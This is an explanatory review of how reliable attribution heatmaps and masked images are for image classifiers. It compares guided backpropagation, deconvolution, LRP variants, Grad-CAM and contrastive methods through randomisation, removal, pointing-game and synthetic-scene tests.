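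A small distance between the pictures for two classes strongly suggests that the class doesn't matter, but a large distance doesn't prove that either picture shows the right evidence. Two patterns of noise can also be far apart. Gradients differed greatly between classes even in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the classes mean nothing.

In another test, Nie and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked the same, but VGG-16 now classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed considerably, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. This was a single photograph, but one would expect this result from methods that mostly reconstruct their input.

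In a random network, a guided backpropagation picture looks roughly like the original image, as if every mask value were 1. In a trained network, it is closer to a masked image whose mask keeps certain edges and textures, whichever class the user selects. A reader who sees a crisp cat on a plain background could easily mistake it for the network's evidence for "cat". The simplest check is to make a second picture for an unrelated class, such as "boat", and see whether the cat is still there.

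### The chosen neuron matters little

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) had already found a similar problem with inner neurons. They compared eight versions of the backward pass, including gradients, deconvolution and a combination of the two that closely resembles guided backpropagation.

They kept the switches and active ReLUs from one photograph and changed only the starting point, using the most active neuron, then a random one, and finally a random mixture of all neurons. The pictures barely differed, especially for layers near the output. This was true even of gradients, which seems to contradict Nie and colleagues. But gradient heatmaps for two classes can differ at many pixels and still highlight the same object, so they may look alike to a person even if they differ greatly by a numerical measure.

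This finding weakens the grass example. Zeiler and Fergus selected photographs that strongly activated the feature, so the photographs were already typical of it before deconvolution. If another neuron would have given almost the same pictures, the grass in them is weaker evidence about the chosen feature. The grey square test is better evidence because it measures the feature's activity directly.

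Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much information about the photograph the switches and ReLUs contain. They trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output together with this information. Reconstructions that used the switches alone had a 36 per cent lower error than those that used the active ReLUs alone, and using both reduced the error by a further 15 per cent. Yet the switches had only a small effect on how sharp the pictures looked, while discarding negative signals as they passed back through the network had the largest effect.

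Finally, they used the pictures to outline the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the correct outline by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, an early convolutional network, gradients scored 57.1 per cent, the combined method 55.6 and deconvolution 48.3. A fixed blob in the middle of the image scored 46.3. Gradients and the combined method can therefore locate the main object, but they locate it whichever class the user chooses.

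### LRP can have the same problem

Masking an image with LRP scores doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that guided backpropagation fails a randomisation test, and *When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that deconvolution and several forms of LRP fail too. With LRP's α1β0 rule, heatmaps for VGG-16 became insensitive to the class.

This happens because α1β0 never passes on negative shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each gives two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left neuron, and another starts with all of it on the right.

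| Layers passed | Class on the left | Class on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.444, 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.506, 0.494 | 0.494, 0.506 |

After four layers, the two classes have almost identical scores. A real network has many more neurons and its shares vary, but *When Explanations Lie* proves that long chains of non-negative shares tend towards the same result. The heatmaps then differ only in their total, and scaling each mask to its own maximum removes that difference.

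Rules that pass on negative shares can slow or prevent this. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image, was the only modified backpropagation method in the study to pass the test. Anyone comparing a masked image with a guided backpropagation picture should therefore change the class for both.

### Which method finds the important regions

Samek and colleagues compared LRP, deconvolution and gradients with a removal test like the one Binder and colleagues used on LRP rules. They replaced the highest-ranked regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours and measured the fall in the classifier's score with

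AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · ⟨Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))⟩

Here f(x⁽⁰⁾) is the original score, f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score after k removals, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. The angle brackets stand for the average over all photographs. If the score falls from 10 to 7 and then to 5, the drops from the original score are 0, 3 and 5, and their average is about 2.67.

The experiment used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes such as kitchens and streets, while ILSVRC2012 is part of ImageNet. The experiment removed 100 regions from each photograph, 15.7 per cent of its area in total, and repeated the random replacement ten times.

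LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then gradients. On SUN397, gradients did worse than removing regions in random order. All methods did worse relative to random order on the two scene collections than on the third. Samek and colleagues attribute this to clutter, since a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere.

The LRP heatmap files were also smaller, which Samek and colleagues treat as a sign that the heatmaps contain less noise. The table gives the average file size in kilobytes, first for JPEG and then for PNG.

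| Collection | Gradients | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 25 / 183 | 20 / 166 | 14 / 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 | 22 / 177 | 18 / 164 | 13 / 154 |
| MIT Places | 25 / 183 | 20 / 167 | 14 / 155 |

On SUN397, the LRP files are 30 per cent smaller than the deconvolution files as JPEGs but only 7 per cent smaller as PNGs.

All five researchers were among the six who had introduced LRP earlier that year. They argue that the removal test doesn't favour their method, because it doesn't use the rule that relevance must add up to the logit. They also used classifiers trained by others. That is a reasonable defence, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that removal tests are sensitive to the size of the removed regions, what replaces them and which class's score the researcher records.

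The comparison also left out guided backpropagation, and it tested LRP with the ε-rule and α2β1 but not α1β0. It reduced each deconvolution picture to one unsigned number per pixel, so its ranking doesn't measure what a person could learn from the picture itself.

Most importantly, the test used heatmaps only for the class that the network had predicted, so a method that highlights the main object for every class can do well on it. Deconvolution can therefore beat gradients on this test and still be less sensitive to the class.

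### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried to fix the lack of class sensitivity by masking the guided backpropagation picture instead of the photograph:

G = U(M) ⊙ B

Here M is the coarse Grad-CAM heatmap for the chosen class, U enlarges it to the size of the photograph, and B is the guided backpropagation picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation alone shows both animals for either class. After masking, only the cat remains for "tiger cat", with its stripes and pointed ears. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried deconvolution in place of guided backpropagation but found more artefacts.

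Forty-three online workers looked at pictures made from photographs that contained two kinds of object. Each picture explained one of the two classes, and the workers had to say which. They were right 44.44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23 per cent with Guided Grad-CAM. Masking raised the figure for deconvolution from 53.33 to 61.23 per cent. Masking helped, but guessing would be right about half the time, so the pictures were still far from clear.

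Guided Grad-CAM also agreed better than guided backpropagation with a test that covers parts of the photograph and measures the change in the classifier's score. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with this test was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so almost all of the improvement came from Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap.

This fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues. The mask depends on the class, but the fine detail inside it comes from a picture that hardly depends on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues take the visible stripes as a sign that stripes matter for "tiger cat", but the stripes could also be visible just because they have strong edges in the region Grad-CAM selected. The original photograph, masked with the same heatmap, would show them too, in their real colours.

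Guided backpropagation can still help people judge a network. In another study, 54 workers compared pictures from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers meant VGG-16 seemed more reliable, they gave an average of 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. A picture can reflect the quality of a network's convolution layers even if it shows little about a particular class.

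### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use guided backpropagation as a baseline, including on vision transformers. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) tested it on two convolutional networks and a transformer. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranked attribution methods (1 is best) on ten measures of how well they reflect a network's behaviour. Guided backpropagation's average ranks on three ImageNet classifiers were 6.5, 10.3 and 10.4, so its results on one network are a poor guide to its results on another. On the classifier where it averaged 6.5, it tied with a method that covers parts of the image and did much better than plain gradients, which averaged 11.0.

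Newer studies also tend to test class sensitivity separately. *CASE* (2025) proposes a method for making explanations more specific to a class. To check whether the method's highest-scoring pixels still matter to the prediction, it removes the top 5 per cent and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Using both tests makes it harder for a method to succeed just by highlighting the most prominent object.

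In applied work, masks often come from Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026) classifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs of leaves. It scales Grad-CAM heatmaps and uses them to mask the input. It also tests the heatmaps on 200 photographs rather than treating their plausibility as evidence. One test starts from a blurred photograph and restores the pixels with the highest heatmap values first, recording the predicted probability along the way. Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored 0.932 and 0.925, where higher is better, but restoring pixels in random order scored 0.902. Leaves fill most of these photographs, so even randomly chosen pixels often show part of one.

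## What a masked image shows in a cluttered scene

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant among dry grass and bushes. A user computes a heatmap for the "zebra" logit, masks the image with it, and then does the same for "elephant". If the classifier recognises each animal by its own features, the masked image for "zebra" should show the stripes and the one for "elephant" should show the trunk and ears, with the other animal dark in each. Whether the grass should be visible is less clear, because the classifier may have learned that grass makes either animal more likely.

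In practice, the masked image may keep both animals, surroundings that the classifier didn't use, or only a fragment of the right animal.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, tested their method on GoogleNet, a convolutional network, using a scene with an elephant and a zebra. Excitation backprop passes relevance down through positive weights only, like LRP's α1β0 rule. The heatmap for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, found the same problem with LRP on VGG-16, where heatmaps for "zebra" highlighted other objects and much of the background. One would expect this from rules that never pass on negative shares of relevance.

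Zhang and colleagues also show a heatmap that highlights a faucet instead of the sink, and a similar mix-up between skis and ski poles. They say this happens because the objects often appear together in photographs.

A masked image that shows only part of an object is harder to judge. One that shows only an elephant's trunk is correct if the network recognises elephants by their trunks, and misleading only if the ears and legs also contributed.

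### The horse and the copyright tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known argument for looking at relevance in cluttered photographs. It compares a convolutional network with an older technique, Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector method measures edge patterns in many small patches, summarises how they differ from typical patches and passes the summary to a simple classifier.

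The network and the Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 81.6 and 80.5 per cent. But in their LRP heatmaps for a photograph of a horse, the network's relevance was on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's was in the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely, while the network's hardly changed.

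A follow-up study, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), found such tags in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse". Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show that the tag changed the decision.

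A masked image would suit this case because it could show the lettering on the tag. But the researchers found the tag by comparing ordinary heatmaps with the photographs, so the case doesn't prove that masking is necessary.

The heatmaps also helped explain why the network recognized sheep more accurately than the Fisher vector classifier, with an average precision of 74.0 per cent compared with 49.6. The network's relevance followed the outline of the sheep, while the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool. The Fisher vector classifier also counted grass as evidence for "sheep" and a human face as evidence against it. A masked image that drops negative scores would show the wool and the grass but leave the face black.

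Looking at pictures one by one is slow, and it is easy to miss a fault that affects only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore had a program group similar heatmaps. For the Fisher vector classifier, it found four ways of recognising horse photographs:

- a horse with its rider
- a tag in a portrait-format photograph
- a tag in a landscape-format photograph
- hurdles and other riding equipment

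The program also found that, for some photographs of aeroplanes, a neural network wrongly relied on the padding that the software had added at the edges to make the picture square. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. In a masked image, the padding would probably appear as a plain blue strip, which a reader could easily take for sky.

### Relevance outside the object

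Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the use of surroundings with the outside-inside relevance ratio:

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average relevance per pixel inside the box)

The box is a rectangle a person drew around the object. A ratio of 0 means all the relevance is inside the box, and a ratio of 1 means the average pixel outside is as relevant as the average pixel inside.

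The ratio compares average relevance per pixel, so it can be low even when a lot of the relevance is outside the box. Suppose the logit for "boat" is 12, with 9 units of relevance in a box of 10,000 pixels and the other 3 spread over the remaining 40,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The ratio is only about 0.08, although a quarter of the relevance is outside the box.

The table gives the ratios for six of the 20 classes.

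| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats mostly by the water below them. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect it to do much worse on boats out of the water. The neural network generally used less context, except for chairs and sofas. Bach and colleagues saw an example in their own heatmaps, where a network used a chandelier as evidence for "chair".

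The ratio for horses is unremarkable, even though the copyright tag is the most serious fault in the study. A small tag in a fifth of the photographs has little effect on the average. Aeroplanes have the neural network's lowest ratio, so the average would not have led anyone to check the padding either. The ratio is useful for comparing classifiers, but it can't replace looking at individual pictures.

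A masked image for "boat" that shows mostly water is accurate if the classifier used the water. The fault is then in the classifier, though a reader may blame the attribution method. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites earlier studies in which classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and saw a "herd of sheep" in an empty, hilly landscape. An accurate explanation of the second mistake would have to highlight the hills.

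In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the heatmap for "father" in a family photograph fell mostly on the child. A test that requires relevance to fall on the father would count this as an error, but the classifier may use the child to recognise fathers.

The masked image alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The user can replace the water with sand and see whether the logit for "boat" falls, although it could also fall because the picture is unusual. Researchers can also build scenes in which the surroundings contain no useful information.

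### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues compared attribution methods with the pointing game, which measures only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on an object of the named class or within 15 pixels of it. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC and from COCO, a larger collection with 80 kinds of object, many of which appear together in the same photograph.

Large objects make the game easy, so the researchers also reported results for a difficult subset of photographs, in which objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. The table gives GoogleNet's percentage of hits on this subset.

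| Method | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 42.6 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 49.4 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 50.2 | 32.7 |
| Excitation backprop | 60.4 | 37.1 |
| Gradients | 61.4 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 61.9 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 72.3 | 48.3 |

All the methods did better than always choosing the centre of the image, but even the best one missed the object in more than half of the difficult COCO photographs. Some of these misses may correctly show context that the classifier uses, such as a child when the label is "father".

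A hit doesn't guarantee a good masked image either. If the highest score for "elephant" is on the elephant and the zebra's scores are almost as high, the result counts as a hit, but the masked image shows both animals.

### Scenes with a known answer

Arras and colleagues avoided the problem of context by using computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains 3 to 10 simple objects, some partly hidden, on a plain grey surface. A network receives the picture and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background has no useful information, and each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns a single object, so most of the relevance in the heatmap should fall on that object.

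They measured this in two ways:

mass accuracy = relevance on the object / relevance in the whole image

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object

K is the number of pixels in the object. Neither measure requires the relevance to cover the object evenly, which makes sense because a network may need only an edge or a highlight. Mass accuracy is closer to what a reader sees in a masked image, because it measures the share of the mask's total brightness that lies on the object. One very bright pixel in the wrong place can lower mass accuracy a lot but hardly changes rank accuracy.

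LRP with the tutorial's default rules, α1β0 in the hidden layers and the bounded rule for pixels, had the highest average mass accuracy, 0.85. Excitation backprop, which here meant α1β0 in every layer, scored 0.80. Integrated gradients scored 0.71, guided backpropagation 0.58 and plain gradients 0.49. Deconvolution and Grad-CAM were by far the worst. When the network was very confident, LRP's score rose to 0.90.

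Much of the relevance that missed the target fell on other objects. When Arras and colleagues counted relevance on any object as correct, LRP, excitation backprop and integrated gradients all scored above 0.90. In a masked image, this kind of error would leave another object visible, like the zebra that remains in an explanation of "elephant".

Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as the starting image, but only 0.27 with black. The surface is grey, so when the method starts from black, every background pixel can receive relevance just for not being black.

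The researchers also checked their assumption that the network uses the object. They repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object. The three best methods improved by no more than 0.02, so the assumption seems sound.

The test scores are probably higher than a user would get from an ordinary mask, though. For each method, Arras and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the test, including the way of combining the three colour scores. For mass accuracy, the best way was to add their squares, which makes high scores stand out. If a pixel on the object scores 2 and one outside it scores 1, the object has 67 per cent of the relevance before squaring and 80 per cent afterwards.

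The result for α1β0 also may not carry over to the zebra and the elephant. In the synthetic test, different questions about the same picture produce different activations in the network's hidden layers. An ordinary classifier computes the same hidden activations whichever class the user wants to explain. Arras and colleagues use this to defend heatmaps that look similar for different classes. They argue that a classifier trained to recognise one object per picture detects all the important features anyway, so expecting its heatmaps to separate the classes may be too much.

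That explains why the heatmaps look alike, but it doesn't make the masked image accurate. The top layer gives each feature a different weight for each class. If the elephant's trunk lowers the logit for "zebra", a masked image that shows the trunk as evidence for "zebra" is wrong, even though the network detected the trunk.

The ranking of LRP rules also changed. Using the ε-rule in every layer worked very poorly here, although Binder and colleagues had found it better than α1β0 in their deletion test on photographs. A rule that does well on one network and test may be a poor choice for another.

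### Grids of photographs

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) placed photographs of different classes in a grid and computed an attribution heatmap for one class at a time. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in that class's cell. If the relevance is spread evenly, the score is 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid and 0.11 on a 3 × 3 grid.

In GridPG, the simplest version, the network processes the whole grid at once. Relevance in the wrong cell is hard to interpret, because the network may have used the photograph there. DiFull changes the network so that each cell passes through it separately and each logit depends on only one cell. Any relevance outside that cell must be an error by the attribution method. In DiPart, the third version, the convolution layers process the whole grid, but the final layers receive features from only one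 cell. Neighbouring photographs can therefore affect the logit only through features near the edges of that cell.

Plain gradients always pass DiFull because changing a pixel in another cell has no effect on the logit. Grad-CAM can fail it because it averages the gradients over the whole feature map and applies the average to every cell.

Rao and colleagues found that attribution methods generally did worse on 3 × 3 grids than on 2 × 2 grids of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same pattern. Part of the drop comes from the test itself, because the score of a heatmap that spreads relevance evenly also falls by more than half. Grids have sharp borders and no overlapping objects, so they can't show whether a mask would separate a monkey's hand from the spoon it is holding.

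### Real outlines in 2026

In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (June 2026), Murphy and Shrestha used ordinary photographs to measure how much positive relevance fell inside hand-drawn object outlines from ImageNet-S. They tested ResNet-50 on 879 photographs and a vision transformer on 914, and left out objects that covered 2 per cent of the image or less.

They compared eight gradient-based methods, including their own, Reveal-IG, which resembles integrated gradients but starts from random noise and gradually reduces it until the photograph appears. LRP was not among the eight.

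| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Even with the best method for each network, about 40 per cent of the positive relevance lay outside the object. In a masked image, this could make the whole background faintly visible or a few patches bright, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The score also doesn't measure how much of the relevance outside the object falls on context that the network used.

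A second test in the same study gives a reason not to rely on location alone. Murphy and Shrestha added up the scores of randomly chosen pixels and checked whether the sum predicted how the logit changed when they removed those pixels. For plain gradients on ResNet-50, the result was −0.004, practically no relationship, although almost half of the relevance was on the object. The best result, from Reveal-IG, was only 0.08.

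### Subtracting the other classes

When a mask keeps both animals, one remedy is to subtract the evidence for other classes. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three regions of equal size.

| Region | Relevance for "zebra" | Relevance for "elephant" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Elephant | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Grass | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In an ordinary masked image for "zebra", the mask value for the elephant is 60 per cent of that for the zebra. After the subtraction, only the zebra has a positive score, so the elephant and the grass turn black. The elephant should turn black, but the grass does so only because it supports both classes equally, even though it contributed a fifth of the relevance for "zebra".

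Subtraction therefore shows only the evidence that favours "zebra" over the alternatives, not everything that contributed to the "zebra" logit. This is also why contrastive pictures often show only a fragment. Legs and hooves support several kinds of animal, so they may cancel out and leave the stripes.

Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed, makes the subtraction before the backward pass begins. Iwana and colleagues give its starting relevance as

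R_n = z_t for the target class t

R_n = −z_t / (N − 1) for every other class

Here z_t is the target's logit and N is the number of classes. LRP then passes the positive and negative relevance down to the pixels as usual, and the user drops the negative scores. With 1,000 classes and a logit of 12 for "zebra", every other class starts with a relevance of about −0.012. The elephant in the photograph therefore gets the same penalty as a class that isn't in it, such as "teapot".

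Iwana and colleagues proposed softmax-gradient LRP to fix this. It sets the penalties according to the classifier's probabilities:

R_n = p_t (1 − p_t) for the target class t

R_n = −p_t p_n for every other class

Here p_n is the probability of class n. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "zebra", 0.3 for "elephant" and 0.1 for all other classes together. "Zebra" then starts with 0.24, "elephant" with −0.18 and the rest with −0.06, so three quarters of the penalty goes to "elephant".

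In both methods, the starting values add up to 0 instead of the logit, so a user can no longer attribute a share of the logit, such as 75 per cent, to the zebra.

In Iwana and colleagues' examples, contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP separated the zebra from other objects much better than plain LRP did, and softmax-gradient LRP left less background. Contrastive LRP had more trouble with birds, perhaps because ImageNet has about 60 bird classes that share many features. Both methods did poorly when the target filled the whole picture or was a small part of it, as with chocolate sauce on a dessert.

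Their explanation of "spider web" shows why a cleaner picture isn't always more accurate. Softmax-gradient LRP removed almost all of the spider, which they count as a success. But a spider could well be good evidence for a web, and subtraction would still remove it if it supported a spider class more strongly than the web class.

Zhang and colleagues instead subtract the relevance of an imaginary "non-elephant" class, which they construct by reversing the sign of every weight that leads to "elephant". This removed the zebra from their example and improved results on the difficult pointing game by about 11 percentage points on COCO and 12 on PASCAL VOC. A similar subtraction raised deconvolution's result on PASCAL VOC from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent, so the small differences between deconvolution pictures for different classes contain some information about the class.

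When Zhang and colleagues used the heatmaps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the subtraction raised the error rate from 38.7 per cent to 57.0 per cent, because the contrastive heatmap usually covered only the most distinctive part of the object. Showing the masked images made with and without the subtraction is useful, since the parts that the subtraction removes are evidence that other classes share.

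In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues did use masked images to test class sensitivity, again with a zebra and an elephant. Their method uses contrastive LRP to weight the feature maps in a class activation map. They kept only the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the average. On ResNet-50, the masked images separated the two animals even when the feature maps came from an early layer, although less precisely than with later layers.

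In another of their examples, a magpie, only the bird remained visible with the two later layers, but with an earlier layer the bar next to it began to appear too. These examples are single photographs, so they show what the method can do but not how often it works.

### Showing one feature at a time

Subtraction removes shared evidence, but a user may want to keep it and see what each part contributed. The filtering that Montavon and colleagues describe makes this possible. The user runs LRP from the logit down to a hidden layer, keeps the relevance of one feature map and sets the rest to 0:

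R_j = R_j if neuron j belongs to the chosen feature map, otherwise 0

LRP then continues down to the pixels. Suppose the logit for "zebra" is 12 and all of this relevance goes to three feature maps in a late layer: 7 units to one that responds to stripes, 3 to one that responds to legs, and 2 to one that responds to grass. Filtering gives one heatmap for each feature map. The three add up to the original heatmap because LRP divides relevance in the same proportions whether it passes down the relevance of the feature maps together or separately.

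A masked image from each heatmap would show the stripes, the legs and the grass separately. This helps when cues overlap. An ordinary masked image could show a patch of zebra because of its stripes, its outline or its colour, and filtering can separate these cues if the network has different feature maps for them.

Scaling the three masks separately would again make the grass look as important as the stripes, so it helps to print the totals, such as "2 of 12", beside the pictures.

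The pictures also reveal less about the class than the totals do. Below the chosen layer, LRP divides relevance the same way for every class. The class affects only how much relevance the feature map receives and where in the map it arrives. The filtered picture of grass may therefore look much the same for "zebra" and "elephant", even if grass matters far more to one of them.

### Concept relevance propagation

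Filtering shows where a feature is in one photograph, but not what the feature map generally responds to. If a patch of brown fur is visible, the map could be responding to fur, brown things or a rounded outline. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat et al., 2022) addresses this by combining filtered heatmaps with example images.

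For each feature map, a program searches a large set of photographs for those in which the feature map received the most relevance. It then makes a filtered heatmap for each and uses it to crop the photograph or fade everything the feature map didn't use. If the visible pieces are the fur of a dog, a bear and a fox, the feature map probably responds to fur. If they are all brown but include a sofa, it more likely responds to colour.

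Zeiler and Fergus had put deconvolution pictures beside their example crops for a similar reason. However, they chose examples by activation, and a neuron can be very active without affecting the network's output. Choosing by relevance finds photographs in which the neuron contributed to that output.

In one example, the feature map for "fur" was more relevant to the prediction "dog" than the one for "eye". An ordinary heatmap doesn't show this because it adds the relevance from both maps together. Many pixels may receive relevance from both, so a reader couldn't work out each one's share from the brightness of the dog's face.

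The labels are still a person's interpretation. A feature map may respond to several unrelated things, and the top examples may show only one of them. The masks can also make the examples look more consistent than they are, because they hide everything the method scored low. A user who has labelled a feature map "fur" can check the label by covering the fur in new photographs and measuring whether the map's activation falls, much as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square.

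## How much of the picture comes from the photograph and how much from the model

A masked image can look convincing even if its mask has nothing to do with the classifier. For example, multiplying each pixel in a photograph of a boat by a random mask value between 0 and 1 halves its brightness on average, so a light patch of hull with the value 200 averages about 100 and a dark patch of water with the value 50 averages about 25. Single pixels vary widely, but the average over a block of 4 × 4 pixels typically differs from these figures by only about 14 per cent. The result is a dark, grainy photograph in which the boat is still easy to see.

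An edge detector, a simple program that marks where brightness changes sharply, gives a more deceptive picture. It uses no training or classifier, but as a mask it keeps the boat's outline and rigging in their own colours and turns the sky and calm water black, much as a good explanation of "boat" might.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that the heatmaps of some attribution methods closely resemble the output of an edge detector. They also multiplied a photograph by an edge detector's output, which blacks out everything except the edges, and computed heatmaps for the result. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps looked much like those for the full photograph.

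The boat is recognisable in the masked images because it is recognisable in the photograph. A reader can learn about the model only from which pixels stay bright and which go dark, and only if a different model would have led to a different selection.

### Replacing what the network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact.

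In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network again. It memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. As a check, they compared random noise with gradient heatmaps for 50 photographs, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

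Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the model's weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM pictures stayed the same however many layers were random. *When Explanations Lie* traced part of this result to a programming error that kept the pictures identical even after the early layers were randomised. In the corrected test, guided backpropagation pictures still did not change when the last layer, which determines the class scores, was randomised.

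With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the shape of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in the heatmaps after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The heatmaps therefore still marked the same pixels, but the signs showing which pixels counted for or against the class no longer matched.

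Training on shuffled labels had similar effects. Gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM heatmaps became more fragmented. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing useful about zeros. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake the integrated gradients picture from such a network for a real explanation.

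### Why the photograph dominates

Adebayo and colleagues left out the network to find out why the bird stayed visible. They multiplied the same image x by two unrelated lists of random numbers, u and v, instead of by gradients. The products x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v looked alike, especially for images with large black areas.

To see how this happens, suppose half the pixels in an image are black (0) and half are white (1), and each entry of u and v is a random number between −1 and 1. Both products are then 0 at every black pixel, whatever the random numbers are. The table gives the ordinary correlation between the two heatmaps after three treatments of the sign.

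| Scores used | Correlation between the two heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Signed scores | 0 |
| Positive scores only | 0.23 |
| Absolute values | 0.60 |

The two gradients are unrelated, so the 0.60 comes entirely from the photograph. With signed scores, the scores still agree over black areas, but the positive and negative products on the white pixels cancel out.

The same figure of 0.60 applies to masked images made with two unrelated random masks, since mask values between 0 and 1 behave like the absolute values in the example. Masked images therefore have the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found, but it is easier to see. Anyone who knows how the image was made knows that its colours and textures come from the photograph, and can look at the mask on its own. With gradient times input, the scores already include the photograph's pixel values, so the mask still contains them when viewed alone,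 and masking multiplies them in a second time.

Masking also removes the evidence that distinguished the trained network from the random one, because a mask can't show whether a score is positive or negative. Integrated gradients passes the test when researchers compare signed scores. Dropping negative scores keeps more of the difference between the two networks than taking absolute values does, as the 0.23 in the table illustrates.

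The effect varies between masked images. With a Grad-CAM mask, the photograph supplies all the detail but has less direct influence on which region is bright. Randomising the model's weights did change that region.

Plain gradients don't multiply by the photograph, yet even they can trace its edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, followed by ReLUs whose outputs are added up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

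∂f/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl

Here k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. In an even area, the nine neighbouring ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, only some of them are active, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This happens even with an untrained filter, so the edges in a heatmap may only reflect that the network is convolutional.

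### Why the tutorial's default rule depends so little on later layers

*When Explanations Lie* tested α1β0, which Adebayo and colleagues did not. The starting relevances and the weights of the later layers matter less with each layer the relevances pass through, as in the example with two neurons per layer.

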